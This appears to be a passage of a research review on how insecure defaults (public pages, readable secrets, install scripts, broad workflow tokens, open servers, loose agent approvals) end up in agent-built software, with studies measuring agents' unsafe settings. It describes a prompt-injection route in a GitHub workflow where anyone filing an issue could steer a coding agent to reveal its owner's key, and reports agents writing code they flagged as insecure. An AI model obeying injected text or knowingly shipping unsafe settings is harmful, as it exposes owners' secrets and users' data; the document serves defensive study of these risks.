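The objection about public pages is right about the larger figure, 380,000, which is weak evidence about security because most websites are supposed to be public. The 5,000 figure is more relevant, but it depends on Red Access's judgment of what is sensitive, and Axios verified only a few cases. Neither figure gives the share of agent-built applications that expose something by accident, because the total excludes private applications. Red Access also does this kind of research for paying customers, so it benefits when companies worry about such exposure.

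The argument about a single click is weaker. Research on defaults suggests that people often keep default settings even when they are easy to change, and someone who asks for an internal staff schedule may not realize the setting exists. Some of the applications disappeared from public view within days after the companies learned about them, which suggests that at least some owners had not meant to publish them.

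A "public" setting can also expose more than an owner expects. In February 2026, a change at Lovable accidentally let other users read the source code and chat histories of public projects, according to OpenSourceMalware. Owners who made their applications public had not necessarily agreed to share these, and some had pasted passwords into the chat. Researchers reported the problem that month, but their reports were closed because internal documents described public chats as intended. In April, Lovable fixed the programming error and made nearly all previously public projects private by default. The error did not affect private projects, so a project's visibility setting determined whether its owner was at risk.

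### Secrets and the Vercel breach

Applications need secrets, such as database passwords and keys for payment services. Vercel, which hosts many agent-built applications, stores these as environment variables and encrypts them all. But team members could normally open a saved variable and read its value, so Vercel's systems had to be able to decrypt it on request. Developers could mark a variable as "sensitive", and Vercel would then decrypt it only while building the application, according to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*. This protection was optional, so team members could still read any password saved without the mark.

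In April 2026, this default determined what an intruder could read. The attacker compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and through it took over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. The attacker then reached internal systems and decrypted customers' variables that lacked the mark. Vercel (2026) first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of others. It told customers to treat every unmarked password or key as potentially exposed and replace it. Vercel declared the incident closed on October 16.

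OpenSourceMalware traces this breach to malware on a Context.ai employee's computer and to the broad access that the Vercel employee had given Context.ai, not to a coding agent. The readable default increased the damage after the attacker got in. If an agent had saved a shop's database password without the mark months earlier, the attacker could have decrypted it.

Vercel has since changed how its command-line tool saves secrets. In version 51.8.0, the command for adding a variable marks it as sensitive by default for live sites and previews, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*. Variables for development remain readable. The new default didn't immediately apply everywhere, and as late as July 2026, Vercel's lesson *Sensitive Env Vars* still taught teams to enforce it themselves. So for a while, an agent using the command line may have received a safer default than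 a person using the website, whereas with Supabase's tables the website had the safer default.

By late August, Vercel was asking users to classify each environment variable as "Config" or "Secret" (*Config and Secret environment variables*). Team members can read a Config value after saving it, but not a Secret (*Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*). Vercel also retired a policy that let teams force every variable to be sensitive, because it covered ordinary settings as well. The person or agent adding a variable therefore has to recognize whether it is a secret. For example, `DATABASE_URL` sounds like a plain address, but its value often contains a password.

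Neither type protects a secret that the application publishes. Next.js and Vite, another common tool for building websites, copy variables whose names start with `NEXT_PUBLIC_` and `VITE_`, respectively, into the code they send to visitors. OpenSourceMalware reports that agents add such a prefix when a page needs a value, even when the value is a private OpenAI key. Anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can then read the key.

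Agents also write unsafe defaults of their own. OpenSourceMalware often finds code like `process.env.JWT_SECRET || "secret"`, which makes an application use the word "secret" as the key for signing login tokens unless the owner has set `JWT_SECRET`. This lets the application run before anyone has configured it, but until the owner sets the variable, anyone who guesses the word can forge a login.

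## Default permission to run code and accept connections

Letting someone run programs on a computer or build system is riskier than letting them read a database, because they can often get the passwords to the owner's other systems. Coding agents can allow this when they install packages, write build instructions or start a server. Their own settings also determine which commands they may run without asking.

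### Scripts that run during installation

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants smaller product photos, and the agent installs an image library. A package manager such as npm downloads the library and the packages it depends on. Any of these may contain an install script, a set of commands that the package manager runs during installation. The script normally has the same access as whoever started the installation, so it can read the files and keys that the agent can read.

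Most install scripts have a legitimate purpose. An image library, for example, often has parts that must match the computer's processor and operating system, and the script downloads or builds them. But most compromised packages have used install scripts to run malicious code immediately, according to *Mitigating supply chain attacks* from pnpm, a competing package manager. When these scripts run by default, a malicious package can do harm as soon as an agent installs it.

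npm ran every install script automatically until version 12, which came out in July 2026 and runs only the scripts that a project has approved (GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the change). pnpm had already blocked these scripts in January 2025, as *Install script allowlists* (2026) reports in a comparison of package managers. Bun's *Lifecycle scripts* describes a middle course, with a built-in list of trusted packages.

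| Package manager | Install scripts by default | What happens to an unapproved script | What approving one package does |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Blocked | npm skips it | Adds the package to a list in the project, normally for one version only |
| pnpm 11 | Blocked | The whole installation fails | Adds the package to a list in the project |
| Bun | Allowed for popular packages on the built-in list, blocked for others | Bun skips it | Replaces the built-in list with the project's own |

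An agent may not expect that approving one extra package in Bun removes the approval of popular ones such as sharp and esbuild, unless the agent lists them too.

The stricter default breaks packages that need to run their scripts. pnpm stops the installation, but with npm the failure may not appear until the shop's photos fail to load. The agent can fix this by approving only the image library. In pnpm, it can also turn on `dangerouslyAllowAllBuilds`, which lets every package run its scripts. As with Supabase's "permission denied" error, either fix gets the feature working, but a reviewer can see the broad fix in the code change.

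npm 12 also refuses packages that come straight from a Git repository or a web address, unless the user allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a Git package could run code during installation even when the user had turned install scripts off.

GitHub says attackers use install scripts to spread malware as quickly as possible. Blocking these scripts removes the earliest opportunity for an attack, but a malicious package can still act when the application uses it. Some tools therefore wait before accepting a new version, because security companies usually detect malware soon after its release. pnpm 11 waits one day by default. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing upgrades, has waited three days, except for security fixes, which it proposes immediately.

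An agent that works in several programming languages can't rely on the same protections in each. Python's standard installer, pip, has no list of approved packages. It usually installs ready-made packages, which normally run nothing during installation, but when only source code is available, it runs the package's build code. Users can refuse all source packages with `--only-binary :all:`, but then packages without a ready-made version won't install. Rust's package manager, Cargo, runs packages' build scripts whenever it compiles a project, and the project's owner can't turn off a dependency's script. Go compiles downloaded packages without running them.

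opam, the package manager for the language OCaml, has taken another approach since 2018. It runs every package's build commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access and few places to write files. Nobody has to judge each package, although a package that downloads something while it builds will fail.

### The workflow token in build pipelines

A build pipeline tests and publishes a project's code automatically. In GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, a workflow file lists one or more jobs, each made up of steps. GitHub gives each job a temporary token, a key that lets its steps act on the repository. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) lists 16 kinds of content that the token can cover, such as code, pull requests and published packages.

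GitHub (2021) introduced a setting to limit the workflow token's permissions but kept the default of read and write access to everything. GitHub (2023) called that default "too permissive" and made the token read-only by default for new organizations. Existing organizations kept their setting, and a new organization inside an existing enterprise account inherits the enterprise's. The same workflow can therefore have write access to the code in one repository and read-only access in another.

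A workflow can avoid this uncertainty by stating what it needs:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
```

These lines let the job only read the code, because any permission not listed is set to "none". That is enough for running tests, but a workflow that publishes a release or comments on a pull request will fail until someone adds the permission it needs. GitHub warned in 2023 that switching to a read-only token could break workflows that "just work" with the broader one.

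*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no permissions list in 71.2% of the workflows it analyzed. The study assumes that all of these get write access, which is too pessimistic because workflows in newer repositories often get a read-only token. The three problems it rates as most serious are all missing settings.

Even a carefully written list of permissions can be too broad, because all the steps in a job share one token. Moazen and colleagues describe a job that checks a project's documentation. One step finds which files have changed and only needs to read pull requests, while another posts comments and needs permission to change pull requests. Both steps receive that permission, so the first could use it to approve someone's code. In March 2025, an attacker took over the component that performs this first step and made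 it print passwords and keys in build logs, which affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

In October 2026, the researchers collected 12,915 jobs from popular repositories. According to a database of what each component requires, 46.3% of the jobs had at least one step with a permission that only another step needed. Much of this excess is harmless in a public repository. The researchers ran 39 of the affected jobs and confirmed unused permissions in 38, but in only 14 when they excluded permissions to read what is already public.

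GitHub has no permission setting for individual steps. A developer can split a job in two, but separate jobs don't share files, so the workflow becomes harder to write and maintain. Granite, the researchers' own tool, checks each step's requests against a list. In the jobs they tested, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it and slowed steps by an average of 7.9%. But it works only on build machines that a project runs itself, which rules out most small projects.

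### An example workflow that let anyone start the agent

Coding agents can also work inside a pipeline. In GitHub Actions, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Code can review code or sort incoming bug reports. By default, only people with permission to change the repository can start it.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting bug reports overrode this default by setting `allowed_non_write_users` to `"*"`, which let anyone start the agent by filing a report. According to RyotaK's *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), many repositories inherited the setting from the example.

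The broad value was useful because most bug reports on a public project come from people who can't change its code, and the agent would ignore those reports with the narrower value. A comment in the example described the setting as required for such reports, which gave both people and agents a reason to leave it alone. But Anthropic's security documentation labeled the option risky and advised using it only with extremely limited permissions.

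The example limited the agent's token to reading the code and editing issues (GitHub's name for bug reports and similar posts). But the token covered everyone's issues, and the agent also had access to the owner's paid Anthropic key while it read text from strangers. A stranger could use prompt injection to try to make the agent reveal the key or alter other people's issues.

RyotaK reported the problem in January 2026, and a month later someone exploited a similar setting at Cline, which makes another coding agent. Anthropic stopped publishing a summary of each run by default, restricted some of the agent's commands, and made it ignore reports edited after the run began. These changes limit what a misled agent can do, but if a project copied the setting, anyone can still start its agent until the owner edits the workflow. RyotaK advises against using the option at all.

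Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) recommends treating a workflow as high-risk if its agent reads untrusted content and also has access to secrets, files or outside communication. A project can reduce the risk by limiting the agent's permissions. According to a guide by GitHub, its format for agent workflows gives the agent read-only access by default and makes the owner list each kind of change it may make, such as adding a comment. An agent that may only add comments could answer a bug report but couldn't change the code. The owner has to predict what the agent will need, because any task that requires a change outside the list will fail.

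### Servers that accept connections from any machine

When an agent starts a server, such as a preview of the shop's website, the server waits for connections at a particular address. If the address is `127.0.0.1`, also called localhost, it accepts connections only from the same computer. A server at `0.0.0.0` accepts them from any machine that can reach the computer, which could mean everyone on a café's Wi-Fi network or, for a cloud server without a firewall, everyone on the internet.

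The narrower address, `localhost`, is safer but often inconvenient. The owner can't open the preview on a phone, for example. It also causes trouble in containers, the isolated environments in which many applications run, because `localhost` there means the container itself, and the owner's browser is outside it. If the owner complains that the page won't load, an agent may switch to `0.0.0.0`, which also lets other people load the page.

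Inside a container, `0.0.0.0` is fine as long as the container accepts only local connections. By default, Docker's option `-p 3000:3000` opens the container to every machine that can reach the computer. The option `-p 127.0.0.1:3000:3000` opens it only to the computer itself, but most examples use the shorter form.

A login can protect a server that has to be reachable from elsewhere, but some ready-made configurations give it a public address and no login. In 2025, security researchers at Microsoft studied Helm charts, packages of settings for installing applications on Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. The chart for Apache Pinot, a database for analytics, put its main components on a public address without a login. Meshery, a tool for managing Kubernetes, had a login, but anyone who could reach its page could create an account and then start programs on the owner's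 machines. The chart for Selenium Grid, which tests websites, opened a port on every machine in the system and relied on the firewall for all protection.

Microsoft picked these charts as examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. Like many example configurations, they let a newcomer see the product working right away. An agent that installs one for a company's real data therefore inherits settings suited to a demonstration.

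The tools that agents use can also lack logins. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents use outside tools through programs called MCP servers. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan warn that MCP has no authentication by default, so whoever builds or installs a server has to add it.

Until June 2025, Anthropic's MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, had a serious security flaw. The component that starts programs on the developer's computer accepted instructions without a login from any machine that could reach it. Listening only on localhost would not have solved the problem, because websites open in the developer's browser can also send requests to programs on the same computer. Version 0.14.1 added a secret token for each session. The tool normally passes this token to the developer's browser automatically, so most users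 get the safer default without extra work, but scripts that contact the tool directly have to supply the token.

### Approval, sandboxing and workspace trust

Coding agents have settings that limit what they can do on the user's computer. Approval rules determine which commands an agent may run without asking. A sandbox restricts the files and networks those commands can reach. Workspace trust determines whether settings that come with a project take effect before the user has said they trust the project.

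| Setting | Permissive value | What it permits | Narrower value | What the narrower value breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | `Bash(python:*)` | Any Python program, without asking | Approve only the commands a task needs | The agent stops more often and waits |
| Sandbox | Off | Commands can reach whatever the user can | Only the project's files and chosen websites | Tasks that need other files, networks or passwords |
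| Workspace trust | Project settings apply at once | A stranger's project can approve its own commands | Settings apply after the user agrees | Setups that must run with nobody present |

Defaults differ between agents and change with new versions. Claude Code runs some commands without approval, including ones that only display a file. Its users can also choose a mode that skips approval prompts, and a project's settings files could once turn this mode on. *Scanning the Harness* notes that Claude Code has ignored that setting in project files since version 2.1.257. A team that relied on it now has to enable the mode on each computer.

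Some other programming tools ask before they let a project run code. mise, which installs the right versions of languages and tools for a project, asks for permission the first time someone enters a folder whose settings can run commands, and remembers the answer. Composer, the package manager for PHP, asks before it activates a new plugin. If nobody is there to answer, it installs the plugin but doesn't run it. This is a fail-safe default for agents that work alone, as long as the agent doesn't approve the plugin itself.

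### The survey of OpenClaw files

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging apps. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed every OpenClaw configuration file it could find through GitHub's search on April 27, 2026. It found 104 files in 88 repositories, including templates, backups of people's settings and 14 files it classed as active deployments. Removing duplicates and files that couldn't be parsed left 82.

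The researchers checked whether each file limited commands, set up a sandbox, and required a login to the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that accepts connections.

| Type of file | Number | Limits on commands | Sandbox | Gateway login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Community templates for Docker | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All parsed files, including other types | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

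Most people who published backups had thought about who could contact their agent, but none had used these settings to restrict what it could do afterward. A login doesn't help if the agent misbehaves while serving someone who logged in properly.

The zero counts are uncertain because the researchers searched for a fixed list of setting names, such as `tools.sandbox`, and would have missed a sandbox set up under another name or outside the file. If a file had no login setting, OpenClaw's default for that version would have applied, so the gateway was not necessarily open. People who publish their settings on GitHub may also be more careful or less careful than other users.

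Six of the seven Docker templates in the survey include a login, but only one limits commands, so someone who copies one will probably get a login but no limit on commands. Zhang and colleagues also downloaded 393 templates from the two largest community collections. These templates describe an agent's personality and rules in plain text, and 177 of them (45%) contain some security advice for the model, such as never to record keys. Neither collection includes a configuration file, so an agent built from one of these templates still has OpenClaw's defaults, even if the text gives the impression that its author has dealt with security. The researchers didn't trace who had copied which template, so it is unclear how many of the 82 files got their settings from one.

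Some users had tried stricter settings and given up. One user said in a bug report that approval requests took 20 to 30 minutes a day, so they had loosened the setting. Another reported that choosing "Always Allow" for a command that only displays the current user's name had permanently approved the whole command shell.

### The September 2026 scan

*Scanning the Harness* covers many more projects and several coding agents. It uses repositories found through GitHub topics, README files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, a method that favors projects that advertise their agent tools. Of the 3,171 repositories kept, 2,660 were setups that combined several kinds of agent files, and 511 were collections of skills. A program searched the files for fixed patterns.

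| Pattern | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant kind of file |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server with no version specified | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skill that approves a broad set of commands | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| At least one of these | 15.4% | |

A typical MCP entry is `npx -y @scope/server`, which can download the latest version of a package and start it without confirmation. The same project may then run different code next month, even if nobody has changed its files. npm's new block on install scripts offers little protection because the command runs the downloaded program anyway. Naming a version stops the package from changing, but then security fixes arrive only when someone updates the version number.

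In Claude Code, an approval in a skill lasts only until the user's next message, and rules that forbid a command or require a prompt still apply.

The scan's error rate is unknown because the authors did not measure its accuracy against an independent standard. They wrote a second program to recheck the findings, had a Claude model judge the doubtful ones, and compared the results with one author's review. The review agreed with the recorded results in 93.3% of 743 cases, but in only 70.7% of the 157 cases the model judged. After adjusting for chance, the agreement score for those 157 cases was 0.23, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

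Both programs also wrongly treated approval of `find`, a command that searches for files, as permission to run any other program, although Claude Code specifically rules this out. The researchers removed 62 findings for this reason. They didn't check the projects that the scanner had passed, so nobody knows how many broad permissions it missed. A finding also doesn't mean that anything went wrong, since the owner may have chosen the permission deliberately or limited it elsewhere.

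### Who bears the cost of stricter defaults

Several makers have tightened their defaults since 2023, and each change makes more work for someone.

| Date | Stricter default | Who has more work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | GitHub's workflow token is read-only in new organizations | Authors of workflows that change the repository |
| January 2025 | pnpm blocks install scripts | Developers whose packages need them |
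| April 2026 | pnpm waits a day before it installs a new version | Anyone who needs an urgent fix |
| June 2026 | GitHub's component for fetching code refuses outsiders' code in commonly exploited situations | Projects that run such code on purpose |
| July 2026 | npm blocks install scripts and packages from Git or web addresses | Developers and package authors |

npm's change made more work for everyone who upgraded. heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues* expected more work at first for developers and companies. Package authors also had to adapt. On the forum of Node-RED, a tool for connecting devices and online services, *A reminder about the turning off of npm install scripts* urged add-on developers to look for alternatives to install scripts. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, pnpm had made the same change eighteen months earlier, so some popular packages may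 already have adapted before the change reached npm's much larger group of users.

GitHub's 2023 change did not apply to existing organizations, so it broke none of their workflows but left them with the same risk. Supabase similarly left the grants on existing tables in place when it tightened its database defaults. This approach brings the maker fewer complaints and saves some owners from having to repair something, but it is worst for owners who never learn that the old default still applies. In June 2026, GitHub instead applied its stricter rule to older versions of the code-fetching component as well. This protected projects that never upgrade, but those that depended on the old behavior had to opt out.

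Some changes add work for people in order to slow down automation. Around January 2027, GitHub plans to stop letting certain npm tokens publish packages without two-factor authentication. A project that releases packages automatically will then need either a person to approve each release or trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a particular build pipeline without a long-lived token.

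An agent can do much of the extra work, such as listing the scripts that npm has blocked and finding out what each one does. It can also run npm's approval command itself, but then the stricter default protects the owner only if the agent has read the script first.

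## How often agents produce unsafe settings, and whether they can detect them

Measurements of unsafe code and settings in agents' work range from 2% to 91%, mainly because some studies count single commands, while others count proposed changes or whole applications. Most studies also count inherited defaults together with the agent's own mistakes, such as writing a password into a file. Safer defaults would prevent only the inherited problems.

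### Setup tasks with OpenHands

Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025) provide an early baseline in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*. They gave OpenHands, an open-source agent, 93 tasks such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. They ran it with five models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude Sonnet), without special instructions about security. GPT-4o then judged whether each of the agent's 12,462 steps was secure.

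GPT-4o marked 1.8% of the steps as insecure, but 21% of the runs contained at least one such step. The share of runs ranged from 16% when GPT-4o was the agent to 27% when Claude 4 Sonnet was. Claude 4 Sonnet's share was highest partly because it took the most steps, since its rate per step was about average.

About two-thirds of the insecure steps exposed passwords or other secrets, for example by writing them into a script. About a fifth gave too much access to files, as with the command `chmod 777`, which lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. In other cases, the agent ran downloaded scripts without checking them or turned off a protection, such as a database login. Most of these insecure steps were the agent's own choices, but it may have copied the commands for running downloaded scripts, because many projects recommend them in their installation instructions.

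Runs without insecure steps succeeded more often. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed 55.3% of these runs, compared with 31.2% of runs with insecure steps. This doesn't mean that caution helps an agent succeed, because a difficult task may make the agent more likely both to fail and to try a risky shortcut.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments against 500 steps that people had labeled. All of its warnings were correct (100% precision), and it found 11 of the 18 insecure steps (61% recall). Most of the steps it missed were debatable, such as shortcuts that might be acceptable on a test machine. If those steps count as insecure, the true share of insecure runs is probably above 21%. The researchers had tuned GPT-4o's instructions on the same 500 steps, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

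They then had the agent redo its insecure steps, with either an explanation of the specific problem or a general reminder about security. The explanation led to a secure step in 70.1% of cases, and the reminder in about 65%. GPT-4.1 corrected 96.8% of its insecure steps on average, and Claude 4 Sonnet 52.1%. These rates may be somewhat high, because GPT-4o again judged the results and some steps might have been secure on a second try without help. Still, the models could often produce a safer step than their first one when prompted.

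### Configuration files in pull requests

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 pull requests that agents had submitted to real projects. It found at least one security smell, a pattern that often signals a weakness but doesn't prove one, in 38.9% of them.

This percentage doesn't apply to agents' pull requests in general. In a workshop poster, Sakib and colleagues say they examined only high-risk files, such as build workflows, container settings and shell scripts. Two language models checked the lines each pull request added, and the researchers counted every smell either model reported.

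| Type of smell | Number | Example | How an agent could inherit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 7,160 | A package with no fixed version | Package managers usually install the newest version if nobody names one |
| Too much privilege | 835 | A container that runs as administrator | Docker normally does this unless someone names another user |
| Secrets | 294 | A password written into a file | By copying an example that contains one |
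| Weak protection | 163 | Debug mode left on | By copying a setting meant for development |
| Open network | 153 | A server that accepts connections from any machine | By copying an example or using the tool's default |
| Unencrypted traffic | 96 | An address that starts with `http://` | By copying an old example |

The last column shows possible routes, because the study did not trace where each smell came from. Supply-chain smells, which make up 82.3% of the total, are the most likely to be inherited. An agent can produce one by leaving out a version number or copying a project's own example. These smells are usually less urgent than an exposed password. Hard-coded credentials accounted for 99.6% of the smells the researchers rated critical.

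Whether a change had a smell depended more on the kind of file than on the agent. The share of pull requests with a smell ranged from 34.9% for Codex to 45.5% for Copilot. According to a blog summary of the paper *Trust but Verify*, about 36% of changes to GitHub workflows and Docker files had one, compared with 2.2% of changes to application settings.

This method misses many inherited defaults because it examines only added lines, and a default such as Mishap's public error page doesn't appear there.

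### Whole applications built by agents

A widely repeated claim about the security of 10,517 agent-built applications comes from an early version of *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). The current version covers 9,041 applications, in which AI wrote at least 90% of the code and at least 90% of the saved changes. The blog post *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications* summarizes a version that used an 85% threshold.

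In both versions, the researchers tested only 200 applications. For the current version, they chose these at random from 984 web applications that were publicly online. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, with different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates, used another agent to check whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and reviewed the remaining cases by hand. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two-thirds of which they rated high or critical. At least one vulnerability was present in 91.0% of the applications.

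*The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications* sorts the 1,471 vulnerabilities in the early version by type. Only 72 (5%) were security misconfigurations, the category closest to inherited defaults. Another 530 (36%) were access control failures. Some of these may have come from defaults, for instance if an agent created a database table without setting access rules, but others were plainly the agent's own mistakes. In one case, an agent added a permission check to a new part of an application and left it out of 11 existing parts.

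The sample consists of open-source projects built with Claude Code or Lovable, so it may not represent the many private applications built with these tools. There is also no comparison group of human-written applications. According to the blog post, access control failures were 20 times as common as in a general industry baseline, but that baseline did not come from the same intensive audit.

### FastAPI and Next.js

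In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested more directly what agents do when a user leaves security choices open. They asked Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) to add logins, file uploads, search, an administrator's area and production settings to a web application. Each agent did this three times with FastAPI, a Python framework (a ready-made base for building applications), and three times with Next.js, another framework.

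The researchers then ran 33 tests that imitated attacks or checked for protections. Of these, 25 covered requirements stated in the prompts, such as rejecting any upload that wasn't a CSV or JSON file. The agents passed the following shares of the 25:

| Agent | FastAPI, three runs | Next.js, three runs | Next.js average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96%, 96%, 96% | 60%, 92%, 68% | 73% |
| Codex | 92%, 92%, 92% | 56%, 88%, 80% | 75% |

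Claude Code did 23 points worse with Next.js than with FastAPI, and Codex did 17 points worse. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the 23-point gap to six tests in which FastAPI's ready-made parts handled the task. One of these parts controls which other websites may use the application. Next.js has no such part, so both agents wrote their own rules and got them wrong at least some of the time. Ong and Vikati attribute the rest of the gap to weaker code that the agents wrote without this help.

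Safer defaults are only part of the explanation. Some of FastAPI's checks run automatically, but an agent has to add the component that controls access from other websites, so FastAPI's advantage there comes from the component's design rather than a default. All six Next.js applications also failed a basic test of whether they worked, while all six FastAPI applications passed, so some of the security tests may have failed only because a feature was broken. The starting projects and programming languages differed too, and three runs are few when the scores range from 56% to 92%. A better test would compare two versions of one framework that differ only in their defaults.

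The other eight tests checked for protections that nobody had requested, and both agents passed about 40% of them. In all 12 runs, the agents prevented attackers from reaching files outside the intended folder, but they never limited repeated login attempts or added the browser security instructions that the researchers looked for.

The study also found a clear case of an inherited default in FastAPI, the framework with the better scores. FastAPI automatically publishes a description of the application's functions, including which ones require a login. Both agents left this description public when they prepared the application for production, and Codex also left on a page where visitors can try the functions. This doesn't give anyone access to the data, but it shows an attacker where to look. Code scanners reported nothing, and the researchers found the problem only by running the application.

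An agent can avoid some inherited defaults by using fewer libraries, but then it has to write more code itself. Claude Code used established packages to create login tokens, while Codex wrote its own token code in two runs. One of the Codex versions did not check which signing method a token used, a gap that attackers can exploit in some systems.

An agent's results can vary widely with the test. On a leaderboard from the security company Endor Labs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced working code for 78.2% of tasks, but code that also passed the security tests for only 10.6%. The same agent and model passed 96% of the FastAPI tests on stated requirements. The leaderboard scores whole tasks and covers flaws in the agent's own code, so neither of its figures measures how often the agent inherits an unsafe default.

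### Comparison with human authors

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared code from five agents with a matched set of human contributions. The study covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The agents' code was less likely to contain a security smell, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 10% of the human pull requests had a smell, for example, about 6.5% of the agents' would. The difference arose mainly because the agents hard-coded fewer passwords and keys and used fewer commands that run text as code.

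This is compatible with the 38.9% that Sakib and colleagues found, because they looked at riskier files and had no human comparison. They also found that people had added 67.6% of the 74 genuine passwords and keys they identified in agents' pull requests, which supports Kraishan's result. But it is unclear how much of the code in those pull requests people wrote, so we can't calculate an error rate for either group from this share.

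*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) compared agents' and people's infrastructure code, the files that describe a project's servers, networks and permissions. The study paired each agent's pull request with a person's from the same project and period. In 2,645 pairs, 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the people's introduced a sustainability smell, a sign of waste or poor organization such as oversized servers or logs that nobody ever deletes. An agent could introduce few of these smells and still open a database to the public, so the result doesn't show how often agents produce unsafe settings.

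The same study has a more relevant figure, the share of pull requests that broadened someone's permissions:

| Author | Pull requests that broadened permissions |
|---|---|
| People, with no sign of an agent | 9.8% |
| Agents, openly identified | 9.5% |
| Agents, working through a person's account | 14.2% |

The higher rate in the last row may be due to chance or to labeling errors, since a language model sorted the pull requests and people checked only a sample. Barrak and colleagues therefore do not treat the difference as established. Broader permissions are often necessary, since a new service may have to read a database. When agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their changes broadened permissions, but the study did not measure how many of these changes granted more access than the task required.

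### Safe file permissions and unsafe debug mode

Models sometimes choose a safe setting without being asked. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven tools from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 Python tasks that tend to produce security flaws. When a task involved a file with sensitive contents, such as one named `secret.txt`, the tools wrote code that let only the file's owner read or change it.

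This seems to conflict with the `chmod 777` commands in the OpenHands study, but the situations differed. A name like `secret.txt` makes the need for privacy obvious. During a setup task, an agent may get a permission error and find that giving everyone access to the file fixes it. The evidence for safe choices is also limited, because only three of the 81 tasks were meant to test file permissions.

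The tools did much worse on other settings. Depending on the tool, 73% to 90% of the answers contained at least one vulnerability. The most common type was exposure of sensitive information. Of the 381 cases, 69% involved turning on debug mode in Flask, another Python framework, which can give visitors a console that runs code on the server. Flask leaves debug mode off by default, so the tools replaced a safe default with an unsafe value, perhaps because so many tutorials turn it on. Amazon's CodeWhisperer never did this, which suggests that the mistake is avoidable.

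### Whether models notice unsafe settings

Models can often recognize an unsafe setting when asked to look for one. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 430 infrastructure scripts from GitHub, of which 341 had a security smell. Given a general prompt that only asked for a security analysis, GPT-4o found 42% of the smells and Gemini found 51%. A guided prompt told the model to identify the tool, list its typical smells and check the script for each one.

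The table below shows the results for scripts written for Ansible, a server configuration tool, and for the detectors from two studies described earlier.

| Model | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general prompt | Ansible scripts | 86% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, guided prompt | Ansible scripts | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, general prompt | Ansible scripts | 86% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, guided prompt | Ansible scripts | 75% | 59% |
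| GPT-4o, tuned prompt (Kozak and colleagues) | 500 steps by OpenHands | 100% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B together (Sakib and colleagues) | 376 changes to high-risk files | 91% | 78% |

The guided prompt helped with some settings but not others. Thirteen scripts opened a server to every network by using the address `0.0.0.0`. GPT-4o found ten of them with the general prompt and all 13 with the guided one. Nine scripts gave a program administrator rights by default. GPT-4o found four of those with the general prompt and three with the guided one. On Ansible scripts, only 7% of its warnings about administrator rights were correct with the guided prompt. The address `0.0.0.0` is easy to spot, but judging administrator rights requires knowing what the program needs to do.

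Firouzi and colleagues also asked the models to write scripts for 89 scenarios that pushed them toward insecure code, for example by requesting an outdated encryption method. Only 7% of the scripts were fully secure. Adding the word "secure" to the request raised this to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. Since the user often asked for the unsafe setting, this test shows how readily older models complied with bad requests but provides little evidence about defaults.

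Models sometimes write insecure code even when they recognize the problem. Some of the code that Morkonda and colleagues collected included the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" According to *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications*, agents in the early version of the study by Deng and colleagues repeated tasks that had led to vulnerabilities, and in 32% of the runs that reintroduced the vulnerability, the agent had mentioned the security concern in a comment.

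Small changes to the request made a large difference in those repeated tasks:

| Change | Runs that reintroduced the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Ask for "production-ready" code | 13% |
| Ask the agent to check its own work | 18% |
| Use a larger model | 33% |
| Ask for "professional" code | 56% |

The blog post suggests that agents took "professional" to mean well documented and full of features. The success of "production-ready" fits the OpenHands results, where reminders also led models to use safer methods they had already learned.

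All these tests gave the model either a problem visible in the text or one it had written itself. None measured whether an agent can find an unsafe default that appears nowhere in the project's files.

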